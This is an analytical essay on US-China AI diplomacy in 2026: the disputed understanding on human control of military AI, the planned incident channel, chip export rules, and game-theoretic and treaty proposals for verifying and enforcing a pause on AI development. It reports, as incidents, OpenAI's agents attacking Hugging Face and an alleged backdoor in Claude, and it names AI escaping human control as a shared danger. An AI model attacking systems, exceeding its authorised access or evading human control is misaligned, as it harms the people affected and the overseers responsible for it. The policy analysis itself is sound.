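Bessent described the military understanding in a CNBC interview on 20 November, and it was not in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then limited the rule to "major military actions" and finally to launching a "major military operation". The first version would cover a drone choosing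 a target, while the last might cover only the order that starts a campaign.

The amount of human involvement is just as unclear. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, pointed out that the administration had not said whether a commander must confirm every strike or could approve the whole operation at once. Even requiring confirmation of every strike might change little, because an officer who had to confirm 400 machine-proposed targets in an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

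It is unclear from Xi's words in Shenzhen whether he made the promise Bessent described. He said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, and the Chinese account mentions no limits on military systems. He had used nearly the same phrase at the White House in September and, according to Xiao, in a July speech to the Shanghai conference that was addressed to all countries. The Chinese account is consistent with Bessent's, but also with the presidents never having discussed weapons.

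The November understanding is broader than the 2024 Lima statement on nuclear weapons but has weaker evidence behind it, because in 2024 both governments put the commitment in writing. A strict version would require both militaries to give up some speed, because a human who really checks each decision slows it down. Liao says that China's army has tried to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries can. The loosest version would change nothing, since a president or general already orders major operations. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

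CBS News reported that the two countries also agreed in September to speed up work on military crisis communications. That may be more useful if an AI system causes an incident, because an officer can call about an accident even if the two sides disagree on what human involvement means.

### The dangers each government names

Washington and Beijing come closest to agreeing on the danger of non-state groups misusing AI. Bessent has suggested these groups as a common concern. The chair's statement from the Shanghai conference called for cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorists, extremists and transnational criminals. Xiao considers preventing such misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and would start with cyberattacks and biological misuse. At the Security Council in September, Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, suggested starting with small agreements,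 such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons.

Both governments also talk about the danger of AI escaping human control, but neither accepts that it calls for slowing down. Trump refused to put on "brakes", and in the same month China's foreign ministry objected to American companies' calls for a slowdown and warned against "fear-mongering". So far, the shared danger has led the two governments only to exchange warnings, which rivals can do without slowing down.

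Each government also regards the other's AI as a threat. Bessent said in November that an American lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said were being used in cyberattacks. China's National Vulnerability Database reported what it called a backdoor vulnerability in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the system. These charges complicate cooperation against criminals. If a gang attacks an American hospital with an open Chinese model, Washington may blame the gang, the company that released the model or the government that allowed the release. However, Hugging Face's staff used a Chinese open model to defend themselves.

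### The chip rule and other strains

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The rule covers foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power they cannot buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. The rule's effect will depend on how strictly the United States enforces it.

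China's commerce ministry said that the restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures. The restrictions were also badly timed for the AI talks, coming eleven days before the planned date of the next round. In September, Xiao had urged both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before the two sides met. Bessent's Treasury had helped draft the restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The department was therefore leading talks on the shared dangers of AI while helping to limit China's AI development.

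American officials would see no contradiction. Bessent said that the human-control understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and a government trying to stay ahead of a rival can still warn it about an accident. But the rule gives Chinese officials a new reason to bring up export controls, as they did in Geneva. The United States is also willing to offer little in return. After Shenzhen, Trump said he wanted only "older chips" sold to China and would accept selling none. According to Bessent, Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy under licence.

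Accusations of copying add to the distrust. The strength of Kimi K3, a model released by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shocked Silicon Valley, and people in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had distilled American models. Distillation means training one model on another's answers so that it gains some of the same abilities at much lower cost. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions against Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry called such proposals a double standard and "AI hegemonism". The dispute makes incident reports more sensitive, because a report detailed enough to help the other side recognise a dangerous behaviour might also reveal something about how the model works.

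The trade truce's next deadline is 10 January 2027. In November, China extended its suspension of a 24 per cent tariff on American goods by only two months. The two sides had not yet set a date for their promised tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. If the truce collapsed, officials would have to decide whether to keep discussing AI under a trade mechanism that had just failed.

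The arrangement depends above all on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things". Trump has two years left in office. A new Congress arrives in January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group says Democrats are signalling that they will press for stricter chip controls. Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, expects the midterm elections to make Beijing less certain about American policy but not to change its approach much. Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University in Shanghai, was reassured that Trump had kept to his China policy after his party's losses, which also shows how closely Chinese scholars tie the relationship to Trump.

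In the repeated game, dependence on leaders has the same effect as impatience. If politics might end the arrangement in any round regardless of how either side behaves, each government should multiply δ by the chance that the arrangement survives the round. With a detection lag of four rounds, cooperation requires a δ of at least 0.84, so two governments with δ = 0.9 can sustain it. A one-in-ten chance in each round that politics ends the arrangement lowers 0.9 to 0.81, and cooperation fails because both governments have less future benefit to lose, even though neither has become less trustworthy.

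### How much it proves that the talks went on

Xi still met Trump three days after the chip rule and discussed AI with him, and the next round of talks was still scheduled as of 24 November. In August 2022, China closed eight channels three days after Nancy Pelosi landed in Taiwan. The chip rule came from the administration China was negotiating with and concerned the technology under discussion, so China had a better excuse to break off talks than it had in 2022.

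But China was patient that week on other issues besides AI. On 24 November, it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, several days before the suspension was due to expire. A Chinese airline also agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, said that Beijing was "having some patience" while the United States decided what it wanted, and that Beijing could still act later. Xi also has reason to want calm before a major Communist Party congress due in 2027. This suggests that China was protecting its relationship with Trump, and that the AI talks survived as part of that relationship.

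The survival of the AI talks is only weak evidence that China values them for their own sake, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that China does or does not value them in this way. A China that valued them would keep talking after a chip rule nine times out of ten, and one that did not might still do so seven times out of ten to protect the truce. When the talks continue, the observer's confidence that China values them should rise only from 50 to about 56 per cent. If staying in the talks had required a sacrifice that an indifferent China would make only two times in ten, the figure would rise to about 82 per cent.

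A harder test would come if China retaliated over chips but kept the AI dialogue going, or if the United States sent a warning through the channel during such a dispute. Neither had happened by 24 November, but the truce deadline in January could lead to one of them.

### How far specialists expect it to go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the modest results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries can agree to. He argues that cooperation is hard because the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The Soviet Union refused missile limits until it had caught up, which supports his argument about caps. His argument applies less well to the incident channel, which could improve even if he is right about everything else, because better warnings do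 not lock in either country's place in the race. McGuire himself thinks the dialogue could help each side understand the risks and build some confidence.

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution also expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University would settle at first for just a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, believed the channel could stay useful in tense periods if the two sides found a way to protect sensitive information.

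Chinese scholars disagree among themselves about as much as the Americans do. Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising in an assessment of the Beijing summit. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University described the Shenzhen meeting as the friendliest of the year but warned against "excessive illusions", because summits would not change the American decision to compete with China. Xiao criticises Washington for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while it expands sanctions and export controls, and Beijing for asking for serious technical talks without having published an agenda for them, which left the United States to shape most of the proposals. Xiao's criticism of Beijing carries some weight because it comes from a centre at one of China's leading universities.

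Most of these judgments are forecasts by people who follow the relationship closely, and few rest on knowledge of what officials said in the meetings. These observers agree that the two governments have set up a forum for talks but have decided little there so far, and the public record supports this.

### What the channel still lacks

Two months after announcing the incident channel, the governments had not said publicly what would trigger its use. The specialists VOA interviewed suggested different thresholds. Triolo would expect a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

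The choice of threshold affects which of the summer's incidents would have required an alert. Under Triolo's threshold, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about the attack on Hugging Face, even though one American company's agents had attacked another company based in the United States. Under Chan's, it probably would not have had to, since no comparable harm followed. Triolo's rule would not cover the breach of the Australian portal, because it happened in neither country. A low threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop reading them, and each alert would slightly embarrass the sender. With a high threshold, the channel might go unused for years, and nobody would know whether it worked.

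Sisson would separate accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She would send a case straight to the two leaders if it affected nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. But the receiving government may not be able to tell an accident from an attack, and the sender has a reason to call everything an accident. Xiao worries that one side could mistake a technical failure for a hostile act and retaliate.

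Triolo thinks both countries first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, because the companies would usually know about them before their governments did. China's AI regulations already required some reporting in 2025. Such rules can speed up a warning only once a company understands what its own system has done. Even a strict rule would not have produced a fast warning in July, because OpenAI took about a week to work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack publicly in the meantime.

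Neither government has named an office to run the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements did not identify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. By contrast, the 1963 hotline memorandum made each government responsible for its own end of the line. Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. Xiao would start with contact points in the relevant agencies, because most people who understand frontier AI work in companies and universities, while governments have the authority to handle a crisis. Until each side names someone, a Chinese official who learns that an American AI agent is inside a power company's network will have no designated person to call, even though a channel exists in principle.

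## What could enforce an AI agreement in place of a common enemy

Unlike the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026, a limit on AI development would require both countries to hold back, and each would want proof that the other was complying. When the Soviet Union was their common enemy, neither needed much proof, because each expected the other to keep resisting Moscow for its own reasons. A limit on AI would need inspectors, threats or penalties for leaving to provide the same assurance.

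### Why states rarely accept inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to assure one state that the other is complying, but not so much that they threaten the inspected state's security. Their online appendix shows that the main results also hold when both sides may arm.

A deal is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies both states. In 1962 no level did so for underground nuclear tests, because inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington might have exposed how weak Moscow was. Satellites later made a deal on missiles possible because they could count silos without revealing much about what was inside.

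AI data centres are harder to inspect than missile silos because the same chips can answer customers' questions, train a new model or analyse images for an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Inspectors who only count chips learn few secrets but cannot tell what the chips are doing. To find out, they would have to examine the chips' work, where they may also see trade secrets, customers' data and military projects. Even sharing a list of data centres is risky, because a rival could use it to choose targets.

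Military sites are the hardest to verify. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states may refuse to open military data centres, which would worry a rival even if the sites held nothing forbidden. As a last resort, a state could shut down its chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm they were off. That would protect its secrets, but the state would get no use from the chips.

Inspection is even less useful once a dangerous model exists. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and ordinary training leaves copies on many machines. Barnett concludes that nobody can yet verify that a state has deleted every copy, so an agreement would have to stop the model from being trained.

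*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes enforcing an AI agreement by controlling chips. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Sixteen H100s running at half their capacity would need about four years to perform that many, so a small hidden cluster would be of little use for evading the ban.

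That safety margin would shrink as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two chips could do in two years what 16 or more do now. The draft therefore also restricts some AI research. These restrictions are more intrusive than counting chips and harder to check.

### How long a state has to respond

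Inspection has to catch enough violations, though not all of them, early enough for the other state to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models how long that state has. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used Anthropic's Claude to derive the algebra and write the code, and says he checked the output himself.

His model has a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn as it closes the gap, so it slows down. When its own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch up is

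ln(1 + u)/r months,

where r is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the moment the leader stops. With u at about 3.9 and r at about 0.13, a six-month lead takes 12 months to erase.

If both countries pause and the follower later cheats, the leader's visible lead is the same as when the pause began, but the follower has more chips, so the leader has less time to respond. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats on the first day needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts a year into the pause needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

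Gan's main numerical case gives both countries the same payoffs. Survival is worth 1 to each, and control over the outcome is worth another 4, which they split evenly unless one of them cheats successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. In the notation of the repeated game:

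- T = 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, for advancing while the other pauses
- R = 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, when both pause
- P = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0, when both advance
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6, for pausing while the other advances

A side caught cheating in time ends up in an open race and gets 1.0 instead of 3.2. Cheating therefore has no advantage once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent. Reaching that chance takes more monitoring when there is less time. If monitors would discover a violation at an average rate of m per month, m must be at least 0.383 divided by the number of months available.

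A monitored pause also has to be better for each country than a race. Gan subtracts 27 × m from each country's payoff for monitoring at rate m. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race before that subtraction, so neither country will accept a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Both conditions can hold only if the leader has at least 6.9 months to respond.

| Months into the pause | Months to respond | Monitoring needed (m) | Value of the pause after paying for it | Better than a race (1.0)? |
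|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

In this example, a voluntary agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Inspectors could still deter cheating at month 24, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

The date depends on the cost of monitoring and how quickly the leader can respond. Halving the cost extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its own programme, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. After the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing in 1961, the United States took nearly eight months to respond fully. A delay that long would leave only four of the initial 12 months, too few for any agreement on these numbers.

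In Gan's model, a follower catches up sooner when its computing power is closer to the leader's. A follower six months behind but with equal computing power catches up in 4.4 months, so an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost could never begin. American chip controls therefore work both for and against an agreement. They give Beijing a reason to distrust the AI talks, but in the model a gap in computing power also makes a pause easier to enforce.

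### What would break the model

Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure is not a forecast. Monitoring in his model costs money but exposes no secrets, which leaves out the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe. If exposure raised the cost by a third, each side would need about 9.2 months to respond, and the agreement would fail at around month ten. Findings in the model are also always true and public, whereas a real government might face a false alarm or be unwilling to reveal how it detected a violation.

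The model also assumes that a temporary lead is decisive, which may overstate the value of cheating. In Gan's own scenario, a follower that cheats throughout a three-year pause overtakes the leader's frozen systems, but the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after it restarts. The model applies only if a state could use its brief lead to do something decisive, such as disable the other's weapons or laboratories.

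The 12-month estimate also assumes that the cheating country can use its whole research programme. If inspectors were watching nearly all its chips, it could use only the ones it had hidden. With 1 per cent of its computing power, its own research would run at a tenth of the speed, and catching up would take about 28 months by the formula above.

In Gan's model, the shared danger has to be large enough to justify inspection, but not so large that neither side would dare to retaliate. His main game uses milder risks than the AI Futures Project scenario on which he bases much of the model. In that scenario, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. When he puts that scenario's risks into the game, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than restart such a deadly race. Its threat to respond is therefore not believable for the first six months,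 and an agreement works only from about month 6 to month 10. With a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but a pause is worth so little more than a race that neither side will pay for monitoring for long.

### Restraint through the threat of sabotage

The two countries could also restrain each other without inspectors or a treaty. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and that no state will make such a bid if it expects sabotage. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

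A state would first use spies and hackers to learn what its rival was building. If the project looked threatening, the state could secretly disrupt the training. If that failed, it could openly launch a cyberattack on the data centre or its power supply, and finally strike them with missiles. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make these escalating responses clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

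The threat of sabotage creates a tacit bargain of the kind Schelling described. It addresses the belief most damaging to cooperation in the repeated game, that one side could gain a permanent lead in AI. If the threat cut a defector's chance of such a lead from one in two to one in four, patient governments could cooperate again.

But the threat of sabotage works only if a state can find the project and stop it. On Gan's payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of discovery is enough if the sabotage always works. If it works only half the time, the chance of discovery has to be 64 per cent. Even successful sabotage may only delay a project. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, a computer weapon reportedly built by the United States and Israel, which destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. Both countries still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A model's weights can also survive the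 destruction of a data centre if someone has copied them elsewhere. And a government that fears sabotage has good reason to hide its projects.

Sabotage could also start the war it is meant to prevent. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas sabotage would require it to strike first, based on what it thinks its rival is about to achieve. If a large American data centre failed during a crisis over Taiwan, officials in Washington might not know whether China was responsible or, if it was, whether it was trying to stop an AI project or starting a war.

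The two sides would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what would justify an attack. Atmospheric nuclear tests were an obvious threshold for the superpowers, but AI has no equivalent. Barnett points out that nobody knows before training what a system will be able to do, or how to measure whether it could dangerously accelerate AI research on its own. A state might cross its rival's threshold without realising it, or conclude that the rival would never enforce such a vague one.

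These problems make sabotage a poor substitute for an agreement, but governments could still attempt it, with or without a treaty. Fear of sabotage may already discourage each side from the most blatant attempts to win outright. The most detailed treaty proposal also permits states to use it.

### What would stop a state from leaving

Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, wrote that proposal in November 2025. They want to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at all mental tasks, until people know how to build it safely. They think this could take decades. The United States and China would lead a coalition open to all countries. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval, and those above 10²⁴ would be illegal.

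Under the draft agreement, either government could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of approval. But approval would require consensus in an executive council whose first members would be the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. In 1946, Baruch wanted no such veto over punishments for breaking atomic rules. The two countries would still have their own intelligence services, which would be a main source of evidence under the draft.

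Article XII contains the real enforcement. A state with credible evidence of a forbidden project could seize chips, sabotage the work or bomb the site, normally after trying sanctions. The council would review the attack only afterwards. The other parties promise not to treat a justified attack as aggression, but a government whose data centre has been bombed is unlikely to keep that promise.

Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, a state could leave on 12 months' notice. Before leaving, it would have to surrender or destroy its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment, and it would remain open to attack if it resumed the forbidden work. These terms would deter a government that wanted to leave openly, but one that had decided to race to build advanced AI would do better to keep its chips and not announce its withdrawal. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem and mention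 stronger options, such as switches that let each country permanently disable the other's chips.

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, builds such options into Plan A, which its *AI 2040* presents as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan's six authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Under the plan, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Each country regulates its own companies, and training takes place only in data centres that the other side can audit.

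*AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Kokotajlo, explains what would happen if the deal broke down. Each side would destroy the computing capacity the other had added since the deal, possibly with switches it controlled inside the other's data centres. The two countries could also build data centres where the rival could reach them without attacking the owner's territory, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

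This would solve much of Gan's problem. In his model, a pause becomes fragile because computing power keeps growing, and Plan A would let each side destroy the added capacity. If computing power doubled every six months, three-quarters of a country's capacity would be new after one year and about 94 per cent after two. A state that broke the deal would be left with roughly what it had at the start.

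The same arrangement would give each government strong leverage in unrelated disputes. China could threaten to switch off American data centres during a crisis over Taiwan, and the United States could do the same to China. The threat would grow as customers and armed forces came to depend on those data centres. Each side would also have to trust that nobody had secretly disabled the switches. The plan's supporters say that the initial monitoring hardware would cost only billions of dollars and that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that countries could declare. If they are right, a secret project would have little computing power available. But Barnett expects smuggling and ordinary sales to spread chips more widely, so the share in large data centres may not stay that high until 2029.

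Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that governments will have no such switches. He examines how a cap on training might end if NATO's members and China signed it. In that case, he writes, a state's main reason to comply would be that a violation would damage its reputation.

Finke proposes that the cap last five years. During that time a new organisation would work out what safety conditions should allow governments to relax it. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it. A state could also withdraw on four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and members would want to keep ahead of an outsider that was building one.

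| Proposal | How long the limit lasts | What makes leaving costly |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | Until superintelligence is safe to build, possibly decades | Loss of chips, then sanctions or attack |
| Plan A, July 2026 | A pause from 2035 to 2040 | The rival can destroy computing capacity added since the deal |
| Finke, July 2026 | Five years, with a possible two more | Damage to reputation |

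Reputation is the weakest of these restraints, and it did not keep the United States in the Paris Agreement or the treaty on missile defences. But governments are more likely to sign Finke's proposal than the other two, because they could leave it. He notes that withdrawal clauses are common, and the 1991 treaty on strategic weapons allowed either side to leave on six months' notice. Plan A would probably bind a state most strongly once it was running, but each government would first have to give its main rival the power to disable much of its economy.

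### Smaller steps

Bessent has suggested that the two governments exchange methods for testing advanced models. They could go a little further and agree on a common test, for example of whether a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Each would run the test at home and tell the other only whether a model had passed. Neither would learn much about how the other's systems worked or be able to check the reported result. A shared test would still give both governments the same definition of a dangerous model, which they would need for any later limit.

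The incident channel could also adopt the deadlines in the draft treaty's dispute procedure, which gives a government 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself. Silence would then be informative, because the government would have promised to answer. The draft's early stages also include advance notice of large training runs, much as the American and Soviet navies gave notice of dangerous exercises.

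Such exchanges would be more useful if they survived trade disputes. Bessent handles both the exchanges and trade, against Schelling's advice to keep such agendas apart. The governments could assign the incident channel and the testing work to technical officials, and agree that those officials would keep answering messages even if ministers stopped meeting. In the earlier example, cooperation failed because politics had a one-in-ten chance of ending the arrangement in each round. If separating the agendas halved that chance, the governments' effective δ would rise from 0.81 to about 0.86, just above the 0.84 they need.

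Keeping safety talks separate from other disputes has a mixed record. Naval officers kept American and Soviet talks on incidents at sea going after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, but China cancelled similar talks with the United States over Taiwan in 2022. Technical staff cannot protect a channel that one government considers dispensable. Linking an agreement to other issues, such as trade, can also deter cheating. It therefore makes more sense to keep warnings separate, since both sides need them most during a quarrel, and to leave open the option of trade penalties for breaking a future limit.

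Uncertainty caused by a change of leaders or social unrest can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, a summary of Vaynman's 2026 book. An arrangement that depends on Trump and Xi may end when either leaves power, but a new leader may also consider limits that Trump or Xi would not.

### Should the leader bind itself?

Many Americans object to limits because the United States is ahead of China, by about seven months according to the estimate Finke uses. Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up this lead under their treaty, since both countries could train models up to the same ceiling. A pause that froze each country at its current level would preserve the lead, but China would probably reject it because it would be kept behind, the same reason the Soviet Union rejected a missile freeze in 1964. Neither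 kind of limit suits both countries while one is clearly ahead. If China caught up, a limit might be easier to negotiate but, by Gan's reasoning, harder to enforce.

Sceptics of arms control add that democracies get trapped in bad agreements. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the arms control process, and that it keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. Washington's failure to impose the sanctions it had threatened over Chinese commercial hacking partly supports this. But Washington confronted Moscow over the Krasnoyarsk radar and later withdrew from two major arms treaties. The argument therefore supports making agreements easy to leave and penalising violations promptly more than it supports rejecting all limits.

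The objection is most persuasive against restraint by one country alone. In Gan's scenario, the leading country loses its lead if it pauses alone for more than 12 months. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of a global catastrophe is 27 per cent, against 80 per cent if both race. Those figures depend on the AI Futures Project's very high estimate of the danger, and on the assumption that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other's AI. Someone who thinks the risk is 1 per cent has little reason to give up a lead to reduce it. Semafor reports that critics of Plan A dismiss the premise that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity, an objection that inspections would not address.

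A lead also does not protect the United States from its own companies' systems, which caused the worst known incidents of 2026. Washington could prepare for a limit without accepting one by learning where advanced chips are and funding research into devices that show what the chips are doing. Barnett recommends both steps, which would also help the government enforce its export controls. Better devices would make monitoring cheaper, and in Gan's example, halving the cost of monitoring makes an agreement last about 13 months longer.
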